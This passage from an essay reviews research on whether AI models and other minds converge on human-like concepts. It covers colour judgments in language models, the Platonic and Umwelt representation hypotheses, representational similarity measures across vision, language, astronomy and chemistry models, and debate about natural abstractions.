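The four models also allowed a rough test of what training on images adds, because only GPT-4 and Gemini trained on them. Xu and colleagues found that these two improved most over their text-only counterparts on scales closely related to sight, including touch and how easy a thing is to imagine. How closely a scale was related to sight explained 70% of the variation in GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5, but only 26% of the variation in Gemini's over PaLM.

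However, the models in each pair differed in much more than their use of images. Xu and her co-authors report that DeepSeek-V3, a later text-only model, did about as well as GPT-4, and they take this as further support for their conclusion that models struggle with sensory features. DeepSeek-V3's score also suggests that better training on text can produce much of the improvement they attribute to images.

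Training on images doesn't guarantee human-like colour choices either. *Human-AI Perceptual Alignment by Playing Hues and Cues* (2026) describes a test in which models trained on images and text chose the colour that best fits a word. They came close to people's choices for words like "banana", "pumpkin" and "pig". For "apple", "axolotl" and "toad", they tended to choose the same shade of blue.

### Looking inside newer models

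Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2026), in *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, returned to Abdou's approach of measuring distances inside the model. They tested six small open models from 2023 and 2024, five of them trained only on text, on thousands of colour descriptions, such as "dull teal", that people had written in ten languages. For each layer, they scored from 0 to 1 how well the similarities between descriptions matched those between the colours in CIELAB.

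The match was weak even in the early layers, where it peaked at 0.20 to 0.26 for samples of 122 English descriptions. In the full set, it fell by about 80% by the last layer. Descriptions that contained a basic colour word, such as "bright red", matched much better, reaching 0.31 to 0.41 in the text-only models. Other descriptions never got above 0.10. The similarities in one language matched those in another considerably better, at 0.56 to 0.71 in the first layer. The researchers conclude that models learn a structure common to descriptions of colour in different languages, which is only loosely related to how colours look.

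Small models are not bad at judging similarity in general. In *Cat, Rat, Meow*, Linhardt, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2025) tested 32 of them, including four of the same models, on which of two words is closer in meaning to a third. Before instruction training, those four matched the majority human answer 66% to 81% of the time at their best layers. The average person matched it 82% of the time.

Loyola's weak match and GPT-4's 91.4% can be reconciled because the two studies measured different things. GPT-4 was answering a question about colour, while the small models were only processing a phrase such as "shark skin", and their numbers for that phrase have to represent sharks as well as grey. Colour could be a minor part of those numbers and still be available when a task requires it. Loyola and colleagues found some support for this, because a simple classifier could use one model's numbers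 to tell warm colours from cool ones with 96.7% accuracy. But the classifier might have done so largely by detecting words like "green" and "blue".

### Whose colours did the models learn?

The text that language models train on contains colour charts, paint catalogues, remarks about bluish greens and an enormous number of hex codes. Mukherjee and colleagues point out that these codes appear in the source code of web pages, alongside ordinary text about what the pages show. A model that matches human colour judgments may therefore have learned only the structure already present in how humans talk about colour. A mind with no access to that talk might never arrive at a similar structure.

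The studies themselves provide good evidence for this objection. GPT-4's colour judgments matched those of people with typical colour vision in detail, but matched those of colour-blind people no better than chance. Most writers have typical colour vision, so a model trained on their writing would learn their colour judgments. Nothing about tomatoes or grass would lead a mind without eyes to prefer those judgments to the judgments of colour-blind people.

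GPT-4's colour categories also change with the language of the question. Russian has separate everyday words for darker and lighter blue, and Marjieh and colleagues found that GPT-4, when asked in Russian, divided the same hex codes roughly as Russian speakers do. The amount of text in a language also seems to affect how many colour terms a model uses. According to *Color Names in Vision-Language Models* (2025), models that also process images use more than 20 common colour terms in English and Chinese, but fewer than ten in most other languages. The paper attributes the gap to the training data rather than to the languages themselves.

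One reply is that models do more than repeat what they have memorised. *Representation in large language models* (2025) describes an experiment by Patel and Pavlick, who gave a GPT model colour codes and their names from one part of the spectrum, then asked it to name codes from another part. The right name was among its top three answers 36% of the time. They then re-paired the codes and names systematically, so that every pair was wrong but the relations between colours stayed the same. The model did just as well, so it can't have relied on remembering particular pairs. But the main objection remains, because the model could also have learned those relations from human talk.

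The theory of natural latents predicts this sort of inheritance, as with the car's registration document and invoice. A language model has millions of such documents, and it picks up their shared colour structure by learning to predict text, without anyone telling it to match human vision. This is good evidence that very different minds will find similar summaries in the same data, but it is little evidence about minds with different data, because the model's text already reflects human vision.

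Marjieh and colleagues introduce their study with a story that fits this reading. Explorers reach a planet whose inhabitants have gone, leaving only a huge archive of text, and try to work out how the inhabitants perceived the world. If they succeed, they will have learned about the inhabitants' colours, even if they have never perceived such colours themselves.

### Training on text without colour talk

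A more direct test would be to remove text about colour and train a model on the rest. Researchers could do this in stages, first deleting colour codes and charts, then sentences that compare colours, and finally every colour word. At each stage, they would train one model on the reduced text and a control model on text with the same amount of other material deleted. Small models would be enough to begin with, since simple word counts already contain part of the structure of colour.

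The final model would never have seen the word "red" in training, so they could teach it an invented word from a few examples instead. They might tell it that blood, rubies and ripe strawberries are "dax", while limes, sapphires and unripe strawberries are not, and then ask whether fire engines and cucumbers are "dax". If the model had already learned a pattern corresponding to red, a handful of examples should be enough to pick it out. If it had to be told about nearly every object separately, the earlier models had probably learned the structure of colour from text about colour.

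A text-only model's failure to recover the structure of colour would be easier to interpret than its success, because colour leaves traces all over a language, such as mentions of people blushing or drivers stopping at traffic lights. In *How do blind people know that blue is cold?*, van Paridon, Liu and Lupyan found that word statistics contain associations between colours and other adjectives, such as blue with cold and red with hot. Even if the word "blue" disappeared, words for things that people used to call blue might still tend to appear near words for cold.

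Researchers could allow for this by running the same test on other properties. If they deleted every word for temperature, the text would still describe ice melting, burnt fingers and people putting on coats. If they deleted every word for shape, it would still describe balls rolling and boxes stacking. If physical temperature and shape are convergent concepts and red is not, a model should need fewer examples to learn an invented word for "hot" or "round" than for "red".

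Researchers could also vary the type of eye on which the colour descriptions are based. They could use photographs that record the full spectrum at each point to calculate what a colour-blind person or a bee-like eye would register, then generate descriptions of the same scenes for each and train a separate model on each set. If the objection is right, each model's colour structure should match the type of vision used to generate its text. Any structure that all the models shared would be more likely to come from the surfaces themselves.

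## Do machines with different inputs form the same concepts?

Human text already reflects human vision, so a text-only model that matches our colour judgements is weak evidence about minds that learn from other data. Models that learn from photographs, starlight or the positions of atoms are a better test. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the strongest case that such models will converge. It claims that neural networks trained on different data and for different purposes are approaching one shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners who see only shadows on a wall take them for the real world. On this view, photographs and sentences are different shadows of the same things, and better models learn more about the things themselves.

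### Counting shared neighbours

A network's representation of an input is the list of numbers it produces for that input. Researchers can compare two networks by checking which inputs each one gives similar lists. They can't compare the lists number by number, because the lists may differ in length and numbers in the same position may encode different things.

Huh and colleagues took 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions, and gave the pictures to vision models and the captions to language models. For each picture, they found the ten others that a vision model placed nearest to it. They then found the ten captions that a language model placed nearest to the picture's own caption, and counted how many of these belonged to the same ten pictures. If Sᵢ and Tᵢ are the two sets of k neighbours for item i, the score for n items is

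m = (1/n) Σ |Sᵢ ∩ Tᵢ| / k

For example, if three of a lighthouse's ten neighbours are the same in both models, it contributes 0.3. Two unrelated models would score about 0.01 on average.

Language models that were better at predicting text had representations more similar to those of the vision models. In a separate comparison of 78 vision models, those that could do more tasks had representations more similar to each other. But the similarity scores between pictures and captions reached only 0.16, meaning that fewer than two in ten neighbours were shared. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or real disagreement.

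"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons to expect convergence. Each extra task rules out some representations, so fewer suit a model that does many tasks. Larger networks are more likely to reach the best representation. Networks also tend to find simple solutions, which narrows the options further. The point about tasks is close to the argument about the mouse and the cat, that most minds have to predict similar things.

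### The condition that observations lose no information

Huh and colleagues also prove a result about an idealised world, which consists of a sequence of events. A sensor gives each event a reading. A network receives pairs of readings, some from events that happened close together and others drawn at random, and learns to tell the two kinds of pair apart. To do this as well as possible, it has to learn how much more often each pair occurs together than chance would predict. For readings a and b, this quantity is

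K(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))]

where P(a, b) is how often the two occur close together, and P(a) and P(b) are how often each occurs at all. The network can store these values in its representation by placing readings with a high K close together.

If a second network has a different sensor, but each event still produces a different reading, the new readings occur together exactly as often as the old ones. K is therefore the same for both networks, and they arrange the events in the same way, whether the readings are pixels, sounds or words.

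The proof requires each sensor to give different readings for different events. A sensor that cannot detect a property such as colour fails this condition, because it gives the same reading for events that differ only in that property. Huh and colleagues note that touch could convey the shapes in their illustration but not the colours, and they call this an important limitation.

Suppose a robot encounters only red cups, green cups, red balls and green balls, all equally often. Their owner stores them by colour, so nine times out of ten the next object is the same colour as the last, but cups and balls are mixed at random. With a colour camera, the robot finds that a red cup and a red ball occur together 1.8 times as often as chance predicts, and a red cup and a green ball only 0.2 times as often. It will learn to represent objects of the same colour as similar. With only a touch sensor,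 it has two readings, "cup" and "ball", and every pair of them occurs together exactly as often as chance predicts, so its data contain no trace of the colour pattern, which is the only regularity in this world.

For cases like this, Huh and colleagues suggest a weaker hypothesis, that two models converge only as far as the information shared by their inputs allows. They tested this by varying the length of the captions, and found that more detailed captions brought the language models closer to the vision models. The weaker hypothesis is consistent with what Wentworth and Lorell say about minds whose inputs contain nothing about hue.

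### Colours from neighbouring pixels

Huh and colleagues used colour as a test case. They took photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images of ten kinds of thing, such as birds and cars. They sampled 300,000 pairs of pixels that were at most four pixels apart and counted how often each pair of colours occurred.

They calculated K for each pair of colours. If 10% of pixels were red and 5% were orange, 0.5% of pairs would have red first and orange second by chance. If 2% of pairs actually did, K would be log(2/0.5), or log 4. They treated colours with a high K as similar and used a program to arrange all the colours in three dimensions, with similar colours close together. Finally, they rotated, resized and if necessary flipped the arrangement to line it up with the human colour space CIELAB.

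The result looked roughly like the human arrangement. So did the arrangements they obtained from two text-only language models by putting 20 colour words in sentences such as "This color is red", much as Abdou and colleagues had done.

The result from pixels is more informative than the results from text because it did not use anyone's judgements of similarity. The program treated each colour as a separate label, so it could not read directly from the camera's numbers that orange lies between red and yellow.

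But the camera may still explain most of the resemblance. Light usually changes gradually across a surface. A tomato by a window gets steadily darker towards its far side, and at its blurred edge the red mixes with the colour behind it. Neighbouring pixels therefore tend to differ only slightly in the camera's three channels, so colours with similar values often occur together. If this is why the method works, the arrangement it recovers comes largely from the camera, which manufacturers design to record the differences that human eyes see.

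The same method would presumably also produce an orderly arrangement if it were applied to a camera with ultraviolet, blue and green filters, but the arrangement would be different. Surfaces A and C from the earlier example would be the same colour in it, and B would be a different colour from A. People also influenced which colours appear in CIFAR-10, because they chose what to photograph and had painted the cars and ships.

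The experiment is therefore good evidence that a machine with a human-like camera could arrive at roughly our similarity structure without anyone telling it about colours. This fits the evidence from macaques, which have nearly the same cones as us and seem to order hues as we do. The experiment has no bearing on the sorting concept, because it didn't test for borders between colours.

### Which kinds of agreement survive?

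Several papers from 2026 re-examined the evidence from pictures and captions. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identified two ways larger networks can look more alike than they are. Some measures give higher scores when the lists of numbers are longer, even if the networks have nothing in common. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, so networks with more layers are more likely to match well by chance.

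To correct for both problems, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items so that pictures no longer went with their own captions. They then repeated the whole comparison, including the search for the best layers. After many shuffles, they had a threshold τ that unrelated data would exceed only 5% of the time, and they rescaled the real score s to

s′ = (s − τ) / (1 − τ)

with anything below the threshold counted as zero.

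Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. With a standard measure of similarity, which compares the overall arrangement of all the items, the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45. With the neighbour score, it stayed at about 0.85. They conclude that networks converge on which things are near which, but not on the distances between them. They call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis and consider it a refinement of the Platonic one, not a refutation.

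*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) defends a larger part of the original claim. It points out that a neighbour score, unlike the other measures, covers only small neighbourhoods and ignores distances. To separate these two differences, the team joined all 1,024 items with the set of links that has the smallest total length. The share of links that two models have in common reflects the arrangement of the whole collection. Agreement on this measure survived the correction and generally grew with the models' ability. When the lengths of the shared links also had to match, the agreement weakened and the trend flattened.

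Two minds can agree that orange is closer to red than to blue without agreeing on how much closer. That kind of agreement would be enough for much of what we have meant by similarity structure.

*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) makes a more damaging objection. Among 1,024 items, there may be only a few other cars to match with a given car, so a vision model and a language model will both pick them. Among millions of items, the vision model may pick a car photographed from the same angle, while the language model picks a caption about the same make of car. Both choices are reasonable, but they no longer match.

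Koepke and colleagues kept the same 1,024 pictures and captions as the starting points and searched for their neighbours in larger and larger collections:

| Neighbours compared | 1,024 items | 15 million items |
|---|---|---|
| Ten nearest | 0.135 | 0.008 |
| Single nearest | 0.058 | 0.001 |

Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections, so the task remained possible. Even a score of 0.008 is far above chance level, which is less than one in a million. Koepke and colleagues accept that pictures and text lead to the same broad categories, and the score remained stable when they expanded the neighbourhood to 1% of the collection. But ten neighbours out of 1,024 is also about 1%, so they argue that the agreement Gröger and colleagues called local was actually coarse.

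To check whether the captions left out too much, Koepke and colleagues used captions of up to 500 words for photographs from ImageNet, a large collection sorted into categories. Longer captions helped, but only up to somewhere between 100 and 250 words. When the researchers compared how models ranked all pairs of items by similarity, vision and language models reached only 51% to 58% of the agreement found between vision models. The correlation was highest, at 0.75, when they kept only the three main dimensions of each representation, and it fell to 0.55 when they included the finer detail.

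Koepke and colleagues used 55 models to check whether newer language models were still moving closer to vision models. On tests of reasoning and knowledge, the trend that Huh and colleagues reported had levelled off, but it partly continued on two tests closer to predicting ordinary text. Koepke and colleagues varied only the language models' ability, and the vision models all came from one family, so improving both kinds of model together might still bring them closer.

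Red and orange are broad categories, so the loss of fine agreement may matter less for them than for telling two similar cars apart. But the better-supported parts of the hypothesis all concern vision and language, and sighted people wrote the captions.

### Does a shared arrangement determine what the concepts are about?

Twelve hues can be arranged in a circle, and so can the twelve months, so that each item has two neighbours. If we pair red with January and continue round both circles, the neighbour score for k = 2 is a perfect 1, but that doesn't show that red and January are the same concept. In 1928, the mathematician Max Newman raised a general version of this objection against Bertrand Russell. He argued that if we know only that the world has a certain structure, and not which relations make up that structure, we know little more than how many things the world contains.

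A correlation between two representations doesn't seem enough to establish that they have the same content. Defenders of the Platonic hypothesis can reply that researchers compared each picture with its own caption, rather than matching pictures to captions by structure alone, so they were at least testing whether two models arrange the same things alike. That reply works for whole pictures but not for the properties in them. Two models might place a picture of a lighthouse near the same other pictures, one because they are all red and white and the other because they all show the coast.

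*Back into Plato's Cave* also cites work on the opposite case, in which two networks behave alike although their internal representations differ. So neither similar representations nor similar behaviour guarantees the other. A more direct test for a property such as colour, which astronomers have now tried, is to find the rule by which one model represents the property and check whether it also works for the other model.

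### Galaxies in visible light, infrared and spectra

Borrell, Dillmann and colleagues (2025), in *The Platonic Universe*, compared how models represent the same galaxies when different instruments observe them. The instruments included a camera on the Subaru telescope in Hawaii, which records mainly visible light; the James Webb Space Telescope, which records infrared; and DESI, which measures the strength of each galaxy's light at each wavelength.

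The researchers tested eleven families of models without further training on galaxies. They measured how well a simple formula could use a model's numbers to predict each galaxy's mass, its rate of star formation relative to its mass, and its redshift, which is how much the expansion of the universe has stretched its light. Models whose numbers gave better predictions also had more neighbours in common across instruments. This was true even when images were compared with DESI's spectra, which look almost nothing like images. Agreement in the overall arrangement mostly showed no such trend.

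The inputs in the infrared comparison differ less than they seem to. Most of the models accept only three-channel images, so Borrell and colleagues put three infrared bands in place of red, green and blue. A model trained on ordinary photographs therefore received recoloured pictures. Only the model that processed spectra had a really different kind of input.

*Shared Geometry Is Not Shared Physics* (Duraphe, Kannappan and colleagues, 2026), which shares three researchers with the earlier study, examined every layer of 36 models and made 139 comparisons between surveys. In all 139, at least one layer showed more shared neighbours than chance could explain, after allowing for the number of layers searched.

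They then tested whether the models also encode physical properties in the same way. They fitted a formula that predicts redshift from a model's numbers for one survey's images, then applied it unchanged to the model's numbers for another survey's images of the same galaxies. They scored the predictions with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions as good as always guessing the average, and negative for anything worse. The formulas averaged 0.503 within a single survey. Between surveys, every score was negative, with a median of −1.43.

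Colour was among the other properties they tested. Astronomers measure a galaxy's colour as the difference between its brightness through two filters, which doesn't involve human cones at all. Models with more shared neighbours were no better at transferring the formula for this kind of colour. And when the researchers statistically removed brightness, colour and redshift from the representations, most of the neighbour agreement remained. Two representations can therefore group the same galaxies for reasons that have little to do with their colour. (Borrell and colleagues did find that removing mass, star formation and redshift always reduced agreement between models, so physical properties contribute something.)

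Duraphe and colleagues allowed no translation between codes, which makes this a strict test, because two minds can represent the same latent variable in different codes. They cite other work in which training a model to translate improved the results. The failures in their test show that two representations can share neighbours without sharing a code for redshift or colour, though both could still contain the information.

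### Molecules as text and as atoms

Agreement between models with different kinds of input is much stronger in chemistry. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. Some take a molecule as a string of characters, such as CCO for ethanol, and others take the positions of its atoms.

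The two kinds of model represented small molecules more similarly than vision and language models represented pictures and captions in earlier work. Models that read a protein's sequence of building blocks agreed with models that receive its folded shape almost twice as well as the best such pairs did for small molecules. Models that better predicted a material's energy also had representations closer to the best model's.

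The condition in Huh and colleagues' proof helps to explain this. A string records which atoms a molecule contains and how they are bonded. The small molecules in this comparison were close to their most stable shapes, so the string nearly determines where the atoms are. Edamadaka and colleagues attribute the agreement to this. The inputs look completely different but contain almost the same information, whereas sight can detect that something is red and touch cannot.

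The chemistry models also show that representations can be similar because they contain little information. When Edamadaka and colleagues tested models on molecules very unlike the materials in their training data, nearly all of them produced similar representations that contained little information. By measures of overall arrangement, these representations were more alike than those for familiar materials. Similarly, images from two black-and-white cameras never differ in hue, because neither camera records it.

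These models' inputs are non-human in that nobody perceives atomic coordinates. But human chemists devised the notation, selected the molecules and decided energy was worth predicting. The models would group sucrose with aspartame as sweet only if something further led them to.

### The Umwelt representation hypothesis

The biologist Jakob von Uexküll used the word "Umwelt" for the part of the world that an animal can sense and that matters to it. *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (Bosch, Sommers and colleagues, 2026) extends the term to machines and proposes that a system's representations depend on what it can sense, understand and act on. An animal's constraints include its surroundings, senses, limbs, goals and energy supply, and a network's include its design, training data and training objective. On this hypothesis, systems that share some of these constraints will share some of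 their representations.

Bosch and colleagues disagree with Huh and colleagues mainly about how to interpret differences between models. If all good models are approaching a single best representation, the remaining differences should be errors that vary from model to model. Bosch and colleagues expect many differences to be systematic and useful. For example, a network trained to recognise dog breeds detects different features from one trained to find tumours, but neither has a better model of the world. Bosch and colleagues also doubt that a bee with a much larger brain and more data would develop human representations.

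They accept that some representations may be universal. Echolocation, sight, touch and whiskers can all detect a solid obstacle, so any animal with one of these senses could use the concept of an obstacle. They explain this by overlapping needs, without assuming a general tendency to converge on a single world model. The earlier comparison of shape and colour suggests the same result, since many senses can detect shape but few can detect hue.

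Bosch and colleagues explain the agreement between today's networks in the same way. People took the photographs, chose the categories and wrote the text, and engineers borrowed parts of the networks' design from human vision. All these systems have a human-centred Umwelt, so their resemblance to one another, or to the human brain, tells us little about systems outside it. *The Wittgensteinian Representation Hypothesis* (2026) instead proposes that capable models converge on the structure of language, whatever their inputs. If they do so only because so much of the data comes from people, this convergence would be another effect of the human-centred Umwelt.

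The Umwelt hypothesis is weak because it can accommodate almost any result. If two systems agree, researchers can look for a constraint they share, and if they disagree, for one they don't. Researchers could test the hypothesis more easily by first ranking pairs of systems by how much their senses and tasks overlap, then checking whether agreement follows the ranking. Bosch and colleagues recommend training models on much more varied data, including smell and echolocation, to find out where the agreement ends.

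### Machines that preferred texture to shape

Even when machines learn from photographs, which resemble what people see, they can come to rely on different properties from people. In 2019, Robert Geirhos and his colleagues tested image classifiers on pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the surface of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People mostly answered "cat", while standard classifiers trained on ImageNet mostly answered "elephant".

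These networks evidently learned to detect visual texture easily, though it is on Wentworth and Lorell's list of possible exceptions. Texture was also enough for their task, since a patch of fur or feathers often identifies the category of an ImageNet photograph. An animal that had to pick things up or avoid bumping into them would have more use for shape.

Later networks rely more on shape. In 2023, a Google vision model with 22 billion parameters relied on shape in 87% of such cases, compared with 96% for people. Bosch and colleagues describe the earlier preference for texture as a systematic difference between humans and most conventionally trained networks. They also cite work from 2025 that made a network rely more on shape by imitating how a child's vision develops.

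This history is consistent with both hypotheses. Huh and colleagues would predict that larger networks with more data move closer to human vision, but if networks do so because researchers gave them more human-like training, the history fits Bosch and colleagues' hypothesis better.

### What other sensors could reveal

Tests on photographs, text and galaxy images leave out most possible inputs, but the physics of a sensor limits the concepts a machine could learn from it. A thermal camera records the infrared that things emit because they are warm. A concept of temperature would be useful to a machine trained on its images, although polished metal looks colder than it is because it emits less. A red mug and a green mug at the same temperature would look identical if their glazes emitted infrared equally well, so no amount of training on such images would teach a machine to tell them apart.

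Radar can detect roughness, but on a scale that depends on its wavelength. By a common rule, a surface seen from directly above counts as rough if its height varies by more than about an eighth of the wavelength. For waves 5.6 centimetres long, that is 7 millimetres, so a ploughed field would be rough and a path of fine grit would be smooth. A robot fingertip that measures pressure and vibration would classify the path as rough, as we do. Stating the scale could reconcile the two machines' results, just as it could for the skateboarder and the driver.

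A hyperspectral camera measures light in dozens or hundreds of narrow bands. If the bands cover the visible spectrum finely enough, a machine could combine them into three weighted totals that match the responses of our cones, and so sort tomatoes from limes exactly as we do. But there would be little reason to design a machine to combine the bands this way if its task were to identify minerals or diseased crops.

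## Could a mind with other senses learn human colour concepts if it needed them?

Defenders of the natural abstraction hypothesis expect a capable enough mind to find ways to detect what its original senses miss, unlike a thermal camera, which can't fit itself with colour filters. Critics think that a mind's senses and goals also affect what it will later find worth learning. An alien could probably learn to use "red" correctly with enough effort, but the two sides would disagree about whether that supports the hypothesis.

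### Do similar concepts require similar minds?

*Abstractions are not Natural*, an essay written for an online forum, asks what would count as evidence against the hypothesis. If a mind with a black-and-white camera has no concept of blue, defenders will blame the camera. If someone from North Sentinel Island, whose people avoid contact with outsiders, has no concept of a laptop, they will say he has never come across one. If a tarantula has no concept of Bulgaria, they will say its brain is too small. Each explanation is reasonable, but together they restrict the hypothesis to minds with similar senses, surroundings and physical limits.

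The essay argues that minds also need similar goals to share concepts, and illustrates this with a game on a board of 36 black and white squares. A player moves a cursor around the board and can flip the colour of the square it is on. One player scores a point for every black square in the top half and every white square in the bottom half. Another scores for white squares around the rim and black squares in the middle. Neither has enough memory to store a separate instruction for each square, so both have to group the squares. The essay predicts that the first player will use the concepts "top half" and "bottom half" and the second "rim" and "middle", although they have the same senses, board and memory.

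With all these conditions, the hypothesis is little more than the claim that identical minds have identical concepts. The essay calls this the Trivial Abstractions Hypothesis.

Wentworth replied in the comments that he fully accepts only one of the conditions, that the minds must live in mostly the same environment. He would count it as a clear refutation if capable minds with different goals or different memory limits failed to converge, provided their goals and surroundings rewarded fairly general abilities and the minds acquired those abilities. He doesn't think they need similar senses either, but he expects that the more their senses differ, the more capable they must be to converge. Humans can't see infrared, ultraviolet, microwaves or radio waves, yet all four became useful concepts for us as our abilities grew.

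Wentworth's version is substantive but hard to test without a separate measure of capability, because a defender could explain away any failure to converge by saying that one of the minds wasn't capable enough yet. Alex Altair suggested measuring how much minds must differ before their concepts do. He was thinking of goals, and guessed that small changes in a mind's goals would hardly affect its concepts. We could ask the same about senses. If we gradually changed a camera's filters from human-like to bee-like, the groups of surfaces it recorded as alike would probably shift a little with every change, whereas a convergent concept ought to stay the same through small changes.

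### What an observer can distinguish

Martín Soto raised a more abstract version of the objection in a published conversation with Wentworth. He suggested that pressure seems a useful concept to us because we care about how gases behave in bulk, but that it might be useless to somebody who cared only about the position of one molecule. Wentworth answered with the argument from the sealed box of gas. For somebody with ordinary measurements, the temperature, pressure and volume already give the best possible prediction of that molecule's later position, so changing the goal doesn't produce a better summary.

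Soto then pointed out that an observer's senses let it distinguish some states of the gas and not others. Temperature, pressure and volume are a good summary for us because they keep nearly all the distinctions we can make that help with prediction. An observer that can make different distinctions might need a different summary. Soto concluded that which abstractions are natural depends on who is observing, and Wentworth agreed.

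He could agree because S can grow. As Soto restated the reply, our eyes can't detect infrared, but we can build a thermal camera and use its images almost as if we saw infrared directly. Observers who learn to do this will keep adding distinctions because more distinctions are sometimes more useful. Their enlarged sets should end up much alike and depend little on the senses they started with. Soto found this reasonable but wanted a quantitative argument for it, which Wentworth did not supply in the conversation.

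The reply also needs observers to have a reason to keep adding distinctions. *Abstractions are not Natural* illustrates this with the honeybee's dance, which bees use to tell each other where to find flowers. Humans learned what the dance means only because some of them wanted to understand bees, and it took them years. In our terms, this is convergence on demand. Defenders may take it as evidence that very different minds converge, but the essay objects that if this is all convergence means, people should stop saying that minds converge "naturally".

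Wentworth replied to Soto that some goals give a mind reason to learn things before it knows what it will need them for. For example, if the players of a board game find out how to win only near the end, a sensible player starts by collecting resources, information and tools that would help with almost any goal. A mind in that position has reason to extend its senses in general, without aiming to match any other mind.

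The history of infrared supports him. In 1800, the astronomer William Herschel measured how much each colour of sunlight warmed a thermometer, because the filters he used to observe the Sun let through different amounts of heat. The thermometer rose most just beyond the red end of the spectrum, where he could see no light. Herschel was not looking for a new kind of light or trying to understand a creature that could sense it.

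### Infrared is easier to learn than a bee's colours

Infrared is a band of wavelengths, whereas "red" is one kind of creature's way of grouping surfaces. Any warm object emits infrared, and thermometers, electronic detectors and some snakes can all respond to it. A species that didn't discover infrared in one of these ways could discover it in another.

A bee's colours offer no such choice of clues. A botanist who measured the ultraviolet, blue and green light from every petal in a meadow would still need the sensitivity curves of the bee's receptors to know which petals look alike to a bee. There are endless possible sets of three curves, each with its own metamers, and the petal measurements don't show which set is the bee's. So a mind that extended its senses as far as Soto and Wentworth imagine would have all the information that determines whether a surface is red, but no reason to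 pick out the red surfaces.

A commenter on the essay compares distance with the metre. People in different cultures have measured in yards, cubits and stadia, so the metre isn't a natural abstraction, but all of them had the concept of distance. Wavelength is like distance, and "red" is perhaps most like the cubit, which people based on the length of a forearm. A cubit is a real length that an alien could measure exactly, but the alien would have no reason to choose that length until it met a human. Even "infrared" depends partly on human bodies, since the band begins at about 700 nanometres only because human eyes are so insensitive to longer wavelengths.

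In his reply, Wentworth also says the hypothesis is more than trivial because natural abstractions form a discrete set. But colours shade into one another, and receptors can vary continuously too, so either colour categories aren't natural abstractions or the set is less discrete than he expects.

### An alien with a spectrometer

Suppose a species without eyes that navigates by sonar wants to sort surfaces by colour as humans do. It has used instruments to discover light and has built a spectrometer, but it still needs to know how human cones respond.

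Such a mind could measure cones taken from a dead person's eye, or it could ask living people whether pairs of lights match. In the 1920s, William David Wright and John Guild had a total of 17 people adjust a mixture of three coloured lights until it looked the same as a test light. Engineers still use a colour table based on those adjustments to check whether paints match. Nobody had to describe a sensation, and an experimenter without eyes could have recorded the settings just as well. Matches alone give only weighted mixtures of the cones' sensitivity curves, but three such mixtures are enough to work out which surfaces will look the same.

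To see what the alien does next, suppose that there are only five wavelengths of light, all equally strong. The table gives rounded sensitivities that roughly resemble those of human cones, and the share of light that three invented surfaces reflect:

| | 450 nm | 500 nm | 550 nm | 600 nm | 650 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-wave cone | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Middle-wave cone | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.3 | 0 |
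| Long-wave cone | 0 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Tomato | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Toy tomato | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Lime | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

For each cone, the alien multiplies the surface's reflectance by the cone's sensitivity at every wavelength and adds up the results. The middle-wave total for the tomato is

0.1 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.05 + 1 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.40 + 0 × 0.60 = 0.195

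A white sheet that reflected all the light would give a total of 1.8, so the tomato produces 0.195/1.8, or about 0.11, of the response to white. The full results, as shares of the response to white, are:

| | Short | Middle | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| Toy tomato | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| Lime | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.22 |

The spectrometer can easily distinguish the tomato from the toy, since one reflects 60% of the light at 650 nanometres and the other only 35%. But the two have the same three numbers, so they would look identical to a human. The lime differs from both only in its middle-wave number. To sort the objects by colour as we do, the alien has to ignore a large difference it can measure and pay attention to one that its instrument doesn't make especially prominent.

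It must also learn where people put the borders between colours. It could show people the 330 standard colour chips that researchers have used to study colour names, ask them to name each one, and then give every new surface the name of the chip with the closest numbers.

### What would it cost?

All this takes very little memory. A table of three curves at 81 wavelengths contains 243 numbers, or about 2,400 bits if the alien stores each to one part in a thousand. Each of the 330 chips needs three more numbers and one of 11 colour names, which take about 34 bits per chip and about 11,200 bits in all. The total is about 1.7 kilobytes, roughly half a page of plain text.

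The result would be somewhat crude. To refine it, the alien would also need to measure the light and the surroundings, learn how people allow for them, and decide whose colours to learn, since people differ. This might make the description many times longer, but it would still be short compared with what the species must already know to build a spectrometer.

Most of the alien's effort would go into finding people and getting their help. However clever it was, it could not have worked out those 1.7 kilobytes on its own, because they describe human eyes and human naming habits. Once it has them, it can predict the same colour readings that a human visual system receives. Wentworth and Lorell assume this kind of agreement about observables when they prove that one mind's latents translate into another's. Their theorem could therefore apply to colour after the alien had done its research, but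 it doesn't show that the alien would have a reason to do that research.

People sometimes work hard to learn through an unusual sense when they need to. A commenter on *Abstractions are not Natural* mentions Tadoma, in which some deafblind people follow speech by placing a hand on the speaker's face and feeling the lips and jaw move and the throat vibrate. This supports Wentworth better than the tomato example does, because speech affects the speaker's face as well as the air, so touch can pick up much of what hearing would. A tomato's colour has no comparable effect that a hand or sonar could detect, so the alien has to rely on an instrument.

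### Red as a fact about humans

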